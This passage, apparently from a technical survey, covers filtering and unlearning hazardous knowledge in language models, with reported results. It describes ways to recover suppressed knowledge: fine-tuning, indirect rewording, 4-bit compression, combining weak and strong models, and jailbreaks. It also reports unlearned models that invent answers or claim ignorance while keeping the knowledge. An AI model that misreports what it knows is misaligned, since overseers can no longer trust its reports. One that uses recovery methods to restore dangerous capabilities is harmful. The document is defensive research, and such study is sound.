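A company can't see what a person asks other companies' models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) had weak models attempt harmful tasks with help from stronger ones, which solved only related harmless tasks. Every weak model did best with this help, and the combinations succeeded more often than the strong models did alone. If two services each limit a user to 1 bit, the user can gain 2 bits, or more if the answers fit together like the pressure rating and the 1,200. To account for this, each developer would have to include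 in Φ everything people could learn from the other services. A weak model running on the attacker's own computer leaves no record that any developer could monitor.

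## Leaving material out of training, and unlearning that provably matches it

A model can't reveal something it never learned, however many accounts a questioner opens. The most direct way to protect a document is therefore to delete it before training begins. Suppose the training procedure M first discards every document on a list that includes the Corvane manual. Training then uses the same text whether or not the manual was in the original data, so for every set S of possible results

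Pr[M(D) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

This is differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0 for the listed documents. The guarantee doesn't weaken as the list grows, because multiplying zero by the number of documents still gives zero. Like any differential privacy guarantee, it also covers every prompt and the released weights.

The deletion has to cover everything that shapes the weights, including later fine-tuning data and any text written by another model, which may have trained on the manual. Even then, the equation guarantees only that the listed documents had no influence on the model. How useful this guarantee is depends on what the list leaves out and on what the model can learn from the rest of the data.

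### Redaction with an imperfect detector

Deleting a whole manual to hide one number also removes harmless content, such as cleaning instructions. Redaction removes only the secret, so the manual reads "Turn the pressure dial to [blank] before starting." *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (Zhao, Li and Wang, 2022) defines a guarantee for this called confidentiality. It requires a model trained on the original data and one trained on a copy with the secret masked to satisfy the inequality of differential privacy. If a program masks every secret before training, the two datasets become identical and the inequality holds with ε = 0.

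An earlier proposal, selective differential privacy, adds noise only to the parts of training that involve sensitive tokens. It relies on a function that identifies all those tokens. Zhao and colleagues point out that a developer with a perfect function could redact the tokens instead and get ε = 0. They find that selective differential privacy gives no meaningful guarantee when the function is imperfect, and that attackers can extract the secrets it missed.

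Redaction does not protect a secret that the detector misses, and ordinary training provides no guarantee that the model won't reveal it. Zhao and colleagues therefore remove repeated sentences, mask the secrets they detect, and then sort the text with a second, more cautious detector. They use ordinary training for text that looks free of secrets and DP-SGD for any text that is doubtful or contains a mask.

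For one secret chosen at random, this works well even with an imperfect detector. If the detector misses a fraction γ of secrets, the guarantee improves from ε to

ln(1 + γ(e^ε − 1)).

With ε = 2 and γ = 1%, the factor equals 1 in 99% of cases and is at most 7.4 in the rest, so its average is at most about 1.06.

The average is much less reassuring for a whole collection. A detector with 99% recall, meaning it finds 99% of hazardous documents, would leave about 100 out of 10,000 in the training data. Each of those 100 still has the full factor of 7.4. If they all reveal the same fact, group privacy gives a factor of e^200, or about 7 × 10^86. Ordinary training gives no limit, even for a single document.

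The table shows what recall means for a fact that appears in 50 of the documents, if the detector's misses are independent.

| Recall | Documents missed out of 10,000 | Chance of removing all 50 copies of a fact |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 98% | 200 | 36% |
| 99% | 100 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 95% |
| 99.99% | 1 | 99.5% |

Real misses are unlikely to be independent, since a detector that misses one French page will probably miss others. High recall is also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that recall is at least 99.99%, a developer would need to test the detector on about 30,000 known hazardous documents and find no misses, and the collection in this example contains only a third that many.

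### Deep Ignorance

The most thorough public test of deletion for hazardous knowledge is *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, some with and some without text related to biological threats. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a final phase with more scientific and instructional text.

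The filter had two stages. In the first, a program searched more than 400 million documents for about 6,000 terms that a language model had drawn from 24,453 biology papers. About 91% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further review. In the second, a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents could review the rest. The whole process took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

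The stronger version of the filter deleted every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. The weaker version used the classifier in the final phase only, and deleted 4.96% of the documents in that phase. To keep the amount of training equal, the filtered models were trained on some of the remaining text more than once.

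The unfiltered model scored about 50% on WMDP's biology questions. The filtered models did clearly worse, and they performed at the level of guessing on a version of the test that hides the answer options from the model and scores each answer's probability separately. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they scored higher than some models that had learned the material and then undergone circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on chosen topics. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general ability in the filtered models on tests of common sense, reading and academic subjects outside biology.

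The models differed more under further training. Ordinary training on Wikipedia text restored the knowledge in circuit-broken models, while the filtered models learned nothing relevant from it. The filtered models also resisted deliberate training on biology papers for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the other safeguards withstood.

Deletion doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information that someone supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text.

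The experiment has important limits. Its models were weak for their size, WMDP is only a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and the filters also discarded a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier had 98% recall and 44% precision, meaning that 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. At those rates, if a dataset contained 10,000 hazardous documents, the classifier would catch 9,800, miss 200, and discard about 12,500 harmless ones.

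### How long the ignorance lasts

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a training run of ten thousand steps costs about $50 in rented computing time. They treat this as the price of restoring the lost knowledge, but full recovery could cost more, because O'Brien and colleagues reported resistance up to that point. The estimate also assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a model, which may be the harder part.

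Maiwald and colleagues tested models that predict protein sequences, with up to 3 billion parameters. Leaving viral proteins out of training made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. Further training on the missing proteins reversed the loss for less than $80 even in the largest model, though the cost rose with model size.

All of this is consistent with the equation at the start of this section, which describes a model's dependence on the deleted documents and does not cover an attacker who supplies them again. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove a more general point by constructing a model whose weights contain no information about the excluded data, yet which learns the unwanted task in a single training step. A measure of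 the information in the weights therefore cannot guarantee slow relearning by itself.

They also dispute the explanation for the resistance in *Deep Ignorance*. In short training runs on WMDP's biology part, the unfiltered model reached 68.9% on the questions it trained on, and the strongly filtered model reached 58.5%. An adjustment that took little compute and left the filtered model's answers unchanged raised its score to 69.3%. On questions kept out of training, the adjustment raised the filtered model's score from 45.3% to 54.0%, still below the unfiltered model's 60.0%. These runs lasted only 293 steps, so they don't show what would happen over 10,000. But they are good evidence that the speed of relearning depends on more than which documents a developer deleted.

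Adding suppression to filtering can make a model more resistant to relearning than filtering alone. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained models on text without medical articles and added steps that suppressed medical knowledge. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as one trained with filtering alone. If the suppression steps use the unwanted text, as this kind of training normally does, the weights depend on it again and ε is no longer 0. A developer may therefore have to give up the formal guarantee to get more practical resistance.

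### Filtering tokens

A document filter keeps or discards whole documents, but hazardous passages can appear inside otherwise harmless ones. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some French from scattered phrases in pages that its developers had selected as English. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites this example and filters individual tokens instead.

The experiments used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous content. The goal was to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. A small classifier labelled each token as medical or not. Neither version of the method trained the model to predict medical tokens. One left them in place as context, and the other redacted them by replacing them with a blank.

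Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering by how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. At their largest model size, 1.8 billion parameters, it would need about 30 times less than a model trained with document filtering and over 7,000 times less than one trained using token filtering with blanks. The effect grew with model size. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology, but not noticeably worse in subjects further from medicine.

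Token filtering is also harder to reverse. The largest model trained with blanks needed 13 times as much medical text to catch up as a model treated with RMU, a common form of approximate unlearning. A model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model, a much smaller advantage than *Deep Ignorance* reported.

The classifier still disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and those labels themselves contained errors. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in random label errors made filtering much less effective. Setting the classifier to discard more text compensated for poor labels but worsened the models' other abilities. They also warn that the favourable trend with model size could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

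### Knowledge in removable parameters

Another response to missed documents is to let the model learn hazardous text in a small part of the network and delete that part afterwards. Shilov and colleagues reserve some of the weights in each layer for this. The training program updates only the reserved weights on documents labelled hazardous. For documents labelled safe, it switches those weights off so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. It updates all the weights on documents with no reliable label.

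If every document were labelled correctly, hazardous text would never update the remaining weights, either directly or through the reserved part, and deleting the reserved weights would be about as good as never training on the text. Unlabelled documents break this separation because they pass through both parts. In practice they cause surprisingly little leakage, because once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, similar unlabelled text also mostly updates those weights.

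Shilov and colleagues measured this on a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After deletion, the model performed as well in Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. An ordinary filter would have let through all 144 million. The share that leaked fell as models grew, though the largest model compared was tiny by current standards.

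*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extends the idea by using separate modules for virology, computer security, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A company could leave the virology module on for approved researchers and switch it off for everyone else. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off worked about as well as filtering its topic out of the training data.

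When half of the labels were missing, the modules did better than filtering. The filtered model predicted the unwanted text as well as an ordinary model does 85% of the way through training, while the modular model did only as well as an ordinary model at 60%. But with the settings used in this test, about half of the updates from text labelled as hazardous also changed the shared weights. No theorem limits what remains in those weights after a module is removed, so a developer has to rely on tests.

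Both methods require training from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move knowledge out of models that had already learned it. They worked with mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts and send each token through a few of them. They added new experts, trained these on hazardous text, trained the old ones on general text, deleted the new ones and applied RMU to the remaining model. In a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, the WMDP biology score fell from 83.2% to 32.4%, and the score on the general MMLU exam fell from 82.4% to 77.2%.

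After 250 million tokens of ordinary further training, the biology score rose to only 42.8%, compared with 78.3% for a model treated with RMU alone. Jin and colleagues put the deleted experts back for that training, so that those experts would absorb any relevant knowledge, and then removed them again. This helps a developer who wants to improve a model before releasing it, but someone who downloads the released model doesn't have the deleted experts and would have no reason to use them this way.

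### What laboratories have reported

Several large developers have said they filter hazardous material from their training data. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, which Anthropic published that August, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, then trained models from scratch. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge, measured as the margin above guessing, fell by 33%. On a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%, a fall from 55% to about 45% would be a reduction of this size. Filtering preserved useful abilities, but the models still learned about two-thirds of the measured hazardous knowledge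 from the remaining data. Deletion guarantees ε = 0 only for the documents that the classifier caught.

Developers of biological models have left out more specific material. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

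### Exact unlearning

A developer may discover a hazardous document only after training. Exact unlearning means changing the model so that it has the same probability distribution as one trained without the document. Retraining from scratch always achieves this, but for a large model it can take as much compute as the original training.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, made retraining cheaper with a method called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training.

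1. The developer divides the data at random into shards and trains a separate model on each.
2. Each shard consists of several slices. The program trains on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, and saves a copy of the model before adding each new slice.
3. To answer a question, the models vote or average their predictions.
4. To remove a document, the developer goes back to the copy saved before that document's slice came in, and repeats the later stages without it. The other shards need no change.

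Suppose there are ten shards of five slices each, and the Corvane manual is in the fourth slice of one shard. The developer repeats the last two stages of training for that shard's small model and leaves the other nine models unchanged. The result is exact because none of those nine was trained on the manual.

In the original tests, SISA made removal 4.63 times faster than full retraining on shopping records and 2.45 times faster on pictures of house numbers. The gain is smaller for harder tasks, and each model learns from only a fraction of the data, which would be a serious handicap for a language model. The gain also disappears when many documents must be removed. If fifty documents scattered at random give the Corvane setting, there is about a 95% chance that all ten shards contain at least one of them, and the developer has to retrain every model.

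### Certified removal

Certified unlearning accepts a small, provable difference from retraining in exchange for a cheaper update. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) introduced a version of it in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*. Write U for the removal procedure, which receives the trained model, the data and the record x. Removal is ε-certified if, for every set S of models,

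e^−ε ≤ Pr[U(M(D), D, x) ∈ S] / Pr[M(D without x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε.

A differentially private model satisfies certified removal with no removal step, since leaving out one record hardly changes the model. Certified removal is less restrictive than differential privacy, because the original model may depend heavily on a record as long as the removal step can cancel that dependence.

The update uses Newton's method, moving the weights by the gradient of the removed record's loss divided by the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. For example, a model with a single weight w is fitted to four gauge readings, 10, 12, 14 and 20, by minimising the sum of ½(w − reading)². The best value is their average, 14. To remove the reading of 20, the program computes the gradient of its loss, 14 − 20 = −6, and the curvature of the other three terms, which is 3. The new weight is 14 + (−6)/3 = 12, the average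 of the remaining readings.

The step is exact here because the loss is quadratic. For other losses it leaves a small error, which could reveal the removed record. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit on this error and add enough randomness during the original training to hide it. When the errors from many removals add up to more than the randomness can hide, the developer has to retrain.

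The proof assumes that the loss is convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Neural networks satisfy neither condition. The method also uses a table of the loss's curvature with a row and a column for every weight, or 10^18 entries for a billion-parameter model. Guo and colleagues therefore applied it only to the last layer of a network whose other layers were trained on public data. If the public data contains the hazardous knowledge, the method doesn't remove it from those other layers.

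In *Remember What You Want to Forget*, Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021) asked how many records a developer can delete before the model becomes inaccurate on new data. Their procedure keeps a summary of the training data instead of all of it, and again assumes a convex loss. With n records and d weights, it can delete about n/d^(1/4) records, compared with about n/√d for a method that relies on differential privacy alone. Ignoring constants, a developer who trained a model with 10,000 weights on a million records could delete 100,000 of them with this procedure, and 10,000 with differential privacy alone.

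*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) drops the earlier requirement of a convex loss. Its method trains the model further on the data it may keep, while limiting the size of the weights or updates and adding noise. The noise gradually hides the difference between a model that was trained on the removed record and one that wasn't. This gives a certificate for an ordinary neural network, but with drawbacks similar to those of DP-SGD. The experiments used image classifiers far smaller than current language models. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have certified the removal of hazardous documents from a large language model's pretraining except by retraining the model.

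### What the remaining documents still teach

Even perfect removal only makes the model equivalent to one trained without the material. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) distinguish observed information, which is in the training data, from latent information, which a model can derive from patterns in that data. Unlearning methods target observed information, and researchers judge them against retraining without the document. But people who ask for unlearning often want a model that can't produce certain content. Cooper and colleagues argue that removing documents doesn't ensure this, and that blocking the content in a model's outputs doesn't remove anything from the model.

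Suppose a developer deletes every document that states the Corvane setting and retrains, but a sales catalogue still gives the pressure rating and a safety leaflet still gives the 1,200 to add to it. A retrained model that can add will still answer 4719. An exactly unlearned model will, by definition, give that answer with the same probability. The developer could also delete the catalogue and the leaflet, but neither is hazardous by itself, and a detector trained on dangerous documents would be unlikely to flag them. For a real weapon, the equivalent of the catalogue might be a chemistry textbook.

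Filtered models learn something about topics they never trained on. In one experiment by Roland and colleagues, a small model trained without stories about deadlines predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model did 65% of the way through training. Much of that ability is knowledge of general English, so the protein models are better evidence. When Maiwald and colleagues increased the models' size from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, unfiltered models got better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and models trained without viral proteins improved 36% as much. A larger model may therefore recover more of what a developer left out, even though ε stays at 0.

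Deletion has a practical advantage over guarantees that compare a model with a hypothetical one. The developer releases the model trained without the listed documents, so anyone can prompt it and measure the baseline. If it outputs 4719, either the list was too short or the remaining documents were enough to produce the answer. If it doesn't, a better prompt might still elicit the answer.

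## Approximate unlearning and the recovery of removed knowledge

Retraining a large model to remove one manual takes a lot of compute, and certified removal does not yet work at that scale. Researchers therefore mostly use approximate unlearning. They train the finished model slightly further to suppress the unwanted knowledge, then test whether it is gone. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) reports runs of 5 to 20 minutes for this extra training on models of 8 to 16 billion parameters. The testing is harder, because a model can fail every question about a fact while its weights still contain it.

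### Three ways to suppress knowledge

Nearly all the methods minimise a sum of two losses:

L = L_forget + α × L_retain.

The developer computes the first on a forget set, such as the Corvane manual, and the second on a retain set of harmless text. The number α controls how strongly training protects the model's other abilities.

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. If p(x) is the probability that the model gives to a text x, the loss is

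L_forget = average of log p(x) over the forget set.

Because the loss is logarithmic, halving the probability of "4719" lowers the loss by the same amount no matter how small the probability already is. The loss therefore has no lower limit, and training keeps reducing the probability, which can ruin the model. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) applied gradient ascent to Llama 3.1 8B. Its score fell from 76.3% to 26.0% on WMDP's biology questions, but also from 60.3% to 23.5% on the general MMLU exam, and by the end the model was guessing on both.

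Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the push fade. It adapts a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but uses only rejected ones, taken from the forget set. The loss compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, whose probabilities are p₀:

L_forget = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p(x)/p₀(x))^β).

With β = 1, the loss starts at 1.39 and falls to 0.02 once the text has become a hundred times less likely. The loss can't fall below zero, so making the text even less likely reduces it very little. A variant called SimNPO drops the frozen copy and adjusts for the length of the text.

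Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP in 2024, changes the model's activations instead. These are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Write h(t) for the activations of token t at one chosen layer, and h₀(t) for those of the frozen original. In the notation of Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, slightly simplified, the two losses are

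L_forget = average over forget texts of Σ ‖h(t) − c × u‖²

L_retain = average over retain texts of Σ ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²,

where each sum covers the tokens of a text. The vector u is a random direction fixed before training, and c sets how far to push. For dangerous text, the later layers then receive a meaningless signal, while for harmless text they receive almost what they did before. The best c differs between models, so a later version, described in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), scales it to the size of the original activations.

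The model card for *Zephyr RMU* gives the original results from Li and colleagues, as percentages. Guessing scores 25% on all three tests.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| Zephyr 7B after RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |

These scores looked very good in 2024 because the model lost most of the measured hazardous knowledge and only one point on general knowledge. An early draft of *The WMDP Benchmark*, which used a predecessor of RMU, also reported signs of robustness. An automated jailbreak search had not succeeded after 2,500 steps, though it broke the original model in fewer than 50. However, Li and colleagues ran the search on only one question from each subject. They also found that unlearning had removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security along with the dangerous material.

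RMU has worked less consistently on newer models. Atil and colleagues scored each model by multiplying how much hazardous knowledge it lost by how much general knowledge it kept, both corrected for guessing. RMU raised Mistral 7B's score from 0.28 to 0.40, but changed the scores of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Olmo 3 7B by at most 0.01. Their modified version of RMU did better than the original on three of the four models but scored zero on Llama.

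Later analysis suggests that RMU works partly by disrupting the model rather than removing knowledge. Dang, Pham and colleagues show mathematically in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that RMU lowers the model's confidence in its next tokens. According to *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RMU mostly floods the activations with "junk" when the topic is hazardous. Clearing the junk made the model coherent again and recovered much, but not all, of the hazardous knowledge.

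### Hidden or removed

A test of whether unlearning has removed knowledge must not teach the model that knowledge again. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) consider unlearning a failure if even one attack that meets this restriction recovers significant accuracy. The attacker may leave the weights unchanged or train them on text with little or no information about the target knowledge.

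Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition. Suppose the Corvane setting had been a different number. If unlearning truly removed it, the final weights would differ only through the randomness of training. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning procedure, Y is the right answer and I is mutual information. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could work out from the rest of the data.

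Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect 785 facts, such as the years of unrelated events, chosen so that knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the others. They have a model unlearn them all, then retrain it on 628 and test it on the other 157. Retraining can't teach the model those 157, so any that reappear must have survived in the weights.

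The tests on Llama 3 8B covered RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers. For facts learned in pretraining, retraining brought every unlearned model back to at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same retraining. This figure slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing gets a quarter of the questions right. For example, if the original model scored 70% and the unlearned model recovered to 61.6%, the unlearned model would have regained about 81% of the original's accuracy above guessing.

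Retraining recovered much of what the model was supposed to forget even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so forcefully that accuracy fell to 25% on the questions it was supposed to still answer correctly. They also attacked a model designed to resist further training, and it recovered as fully as the original.

The results were different for invented birthdays that the model had first learned through fine-tuning. Retraining recovered less than 35% of the accuracy after two of the three methods, though much more after RMU. Experiments that plant facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is.

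The test could still miss facts hidden separately in different parts of the network. Deeb and Roger tried to build a hard case by hiding some people's birthdays but not others'. Unlearning cut accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 98% to 35%, and retraining quickly restored it to 83%.

Text without dangerous content can also undo unlearning, as it did for the RMU-treated model that Jin and colleagues tested. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in an idealised method. They trained a model to imitate another that had never seen the unwanted material, and a few steps of further training still brought the material back. Two models can give nearly the same answers with very different weights, so training a model to answer safely can leave the unwanted knowledge in its weights.

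Rewording a question may be enough to recover removed knowledge, without further training. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, used RMU to remove facts about fictitious authors. When they named one author and asked for the father's profession, the model produced gibberish. When they asked about the father of "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books", it correctly answered that he was a civil engineer. Across all the indirect questions, RMU reduced such leaks by only 6.7%.

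### Compression to 4 bits

Developers often compress a model before deployment by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so compression rounds each weight to the nearest one. If unlearning changed a weight by less than the gap between two values, rounding may undo the change. Sadhu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which this compression recovered up to 83% of the removed knowledge.

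In their own tests, the typical change to a weight was 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest gap. After gradient ascent, compression raised Llama's biology score from 26.0% to 31.0%. In the worst case, it raised the score of a Qwen model treated with SimNPO on computer security questions from 27.0% to about 40%. Rounding can't have undone every change, because Llama's score would then have returned to about 76%. Presumably, some weights lie so close to a rounding boundary that even a tiny change moves them across it.

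Their remedy, MANSU, concentrates the changes and enlarges them:

1. It finds the ten blocks of weights that contribute most to the dangerous answers.
2. It trains only these, and leaves alone the 1% of their weights that matter most for harmless answers.
3. It enlarges any change that is too small to survive rounding.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Biology (%) | Biology after compression (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
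| No unlearning | 76.3 | – | 60.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.0 | 31.0 | 23.5 |
| SimNPO | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.5 |
| NPO | 44.3 | 42.3 | 56.3 |
| MANSU | 43.0 | 39.0 | 57.3 |

Compression made MANSU's forgetting slightly stronger but lowered its MMLU score by three points. MANSU's lead over NPO is small here, and both models still scored far above chance. On Qwen 3 8B, MANSU lowered the biology score only from 80.3% to 61.7%, and compression lowered it further to 58.1%. The forgetting therefore survives compression but is incomplete. The four requirements that Sadhu and colleagues set for unlearning do not include resistance to further training.

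### Making changes that training does not undo

Sondej and colleagues argue that most unlearning is easy to reverse because it changes the same parts of a model's activations that further training changes. They split the activations into principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. For text about biological threats, the largest components represented broad subjects such as viruses, and even common English words, while smaller ones represented specific details. The 50 largest accounted for 36.4% of the variation in activations for harmless text, so altering them damages useful abilities.

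Sondej and colleagues simulated an attacker who retrained the model. Of the attacker's update across all the components they analysed, 34% fell within those 50 components. The share was between 33% and 41% for existing unlearning methods and about 6% for RepSelect.

RepSelect first trains a small temporary add-on that makes the model show the unwanted behaviour more readily. With the add-on in place, it computes one combined gradient for the whole forget set and finds the 512 strongest directions in it. It multiplies the part of the update along direction i by λ_min/λ_i, where λ_i is that direction's strength and λ_min is the strength of the weakest of the 512. The part along a direction 100 times as strong as the weakest therefore shrinks to 1% of its size. RepSelect then applies the update and discards the add-on.

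To make the comparison fair, each method ran until its effect on ordinary Wikipedia text reached a fixed limit. The table shows the average probability that Llama 3.1 8B gave to each token of the right answers to 95 biology questions. For the three rows with further training, the attacker made ten passes over 282 texts, and the table shows the result of the most successful pass.

| Attack | No unlearning (%) | NPO (%) | RepSelect (%) |
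|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Training on related hazardous text | 16.8 | 14.8 | 3.8 |
| Training on ordinary biology text | 16.6 | 14.2 | 2.1 |
| Training on unrelated text | 16.3 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Compression to 4 bits | 14.7 | 14.0 | 1.9 |

RepSelect hardly affected general ability, with Llama's MMLU score falling from 64.0% to 63.8%. Across three models and five forget sets, it lowered the probability after an attack 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five older methods did. The limit on side effects put the older methods at a disadvantage, because it stopped them before they had removed much. But even with a higher limit, they never got below 11%, while RepSelect reached 0.5% at the loosest limit, where it lost about 22 points on MMLU.

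The removal is still incomplete. After the attack, the answers Llama wrote contained 16.9% of the words in the correct answers, compared with 28.3% without unlearning. RepSelect also did worse on behaviour than on facts. After an attack, it lowered the per-token probability of harmful answers about animals by only 13%. Sondej and colleagues point out that this compounds to a thousandfold reduction over 50 tokens, but that figure applies only to one exact wording of an answer.

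In another approach, distillation, Lee, Foote and colleagues first make a model unlearn the material, then train a second model to imitate its outputs. If the second model starts from random weights, it learns the abilities that the first one displays but not those that unlearning has hidden. This makes forgetting more robust, but Sondej and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly as much compute as pretraining. UNDO, a version that needs less compute, starts from a copy of the unlearned model with noise added to its weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues report that it also made unlearning on WMDP more robust.

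Distillation preserves only what the second model learns from the first, so a short run can lose useful abilities. It copies any hazardous knowledge that the first model still displays. In UNDO, the noise may also leave some of the hidden knowledge intact.

### Specifying only what to keep

A forget set can't list every dangerous subject. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, therefore list only what the model should keep, and make it forget the rest. The model generates text, and training lowers the probability of whatever it generated:

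L_forget = average of log p(x) over texts x drawn from the model.

This loss is lowest when every possible next token is equally likely. A second loss trains the model as usual on the material to keep, such as medical questions and answers. When the model is in use, a program checks whether its next-token probabilities are close to uniform, and if so returns a fixed refusal instead of gibberish.

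The table gives average scores on four medical exams and the success rate of 20 kinds of jailbreak on the first of two test sets.

| Method | Llama 3.2 1B: exams (%) | Llama: jailbreaks (%) | OLMo 2 7B: exams (%) | OLMo: jailbreaks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.7 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 29.2 |
| Medical training only | 38.2 | 48.6 | 48.0 | 45.9 |
| Gradient ascent on 40,000 harmful examples | 39.0 | 21.0 | 46.3 | 42.1 |
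| Exclusive Unlearning | 36.1 | 0.0 | 47.5 | 0.3 |

Unlearning from a list of harmful examples failed against many of the jailbreaks, while Exclusive Unlearning stopped almost all of them but lowered exam scores by up to three points. Its larger drawback is that the model loses its abilities outside medicine. Sasaki and colleagues accept that this makes the method less suitable for general-purpose models and recommend it for services with one clear purpose.

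Such a model also keeps much of its knowledge of the biology closest to biological weapons, as does the medical chatbot that Emde and colleagues certified. The jailbreak results cover only prompts, so they are not evidence that the forgotten subjects would stay forgotten under further training.

### Unreliable reports of ignorance

*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested nine unlearning methods and found that none produced a model that could be reliably checked by asking it what it knew. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of heart risks, a model treated with RMU invented a false description, and one treated with NPO repeated meaningless tokens. A model trained by a third method to answer "I don't know" often did so, yet still scored well on multiple-choice questions about the same material.

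Gu and colleagues also added "I don't know" as a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions. Models treated with gradient ascent often chose it because of its position in the list rather than its wording. They chose the fifth option about as often when the researchers replaced its text with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California, and the rate fell towards chance when the option's position varied at random.

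Refusals were also unstable. Gu and colleagues scored models by the share of questions they refused and still refused after one follow-up question. Their method, ReVa, starts with RMU and then trains the model's activations on forgotten topics towards those that accompany a refusal. It scored nearly twice as high as the next-best method. This makes the model more useful to honest users, who get a refusal instead of an invented answer, but consistent refusal is not evidence that the knowledge is gone.

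### Marking dangerous knowledge instead of erasing it

Token Inoculation leaves dangerous knowledge in the model instead of trying to remove it. Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue in *Mark, Don't Erase* that a model can refuse more precisely if it has learned the material it is refusing to reveal. Their program scores each sentence in a collection of biology papers for danger and puts a special marker before those that score above a threshold, about 40% of the collection. They train the model further on this text, then train it to refuse each of 2,000 dangerous questions when the marker is absent and to give the dangerous answer when it is present. The company that runs the model never gives users the marker.

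The table compares methods on Qwen 2.5 14B. The first two columns are multiple-choice scores, and the MMLU column covers biology, virology and subjects outside science. The last two are based on answers the model wrote itself. "Usable detail" is the share of answers to WMDP questions in which at least one of three AI judges found specifics such as procedures or quantities.

| Method | WMDP biology (%) | MMLU subjects (%) | Usable detail (%) | Harmless virology questions refused (%) |
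|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2 | 79.7 | 45.0 | 0.0 |
| Refusal training | 1.9 | 47.9 | 3.5 | 48.2 |
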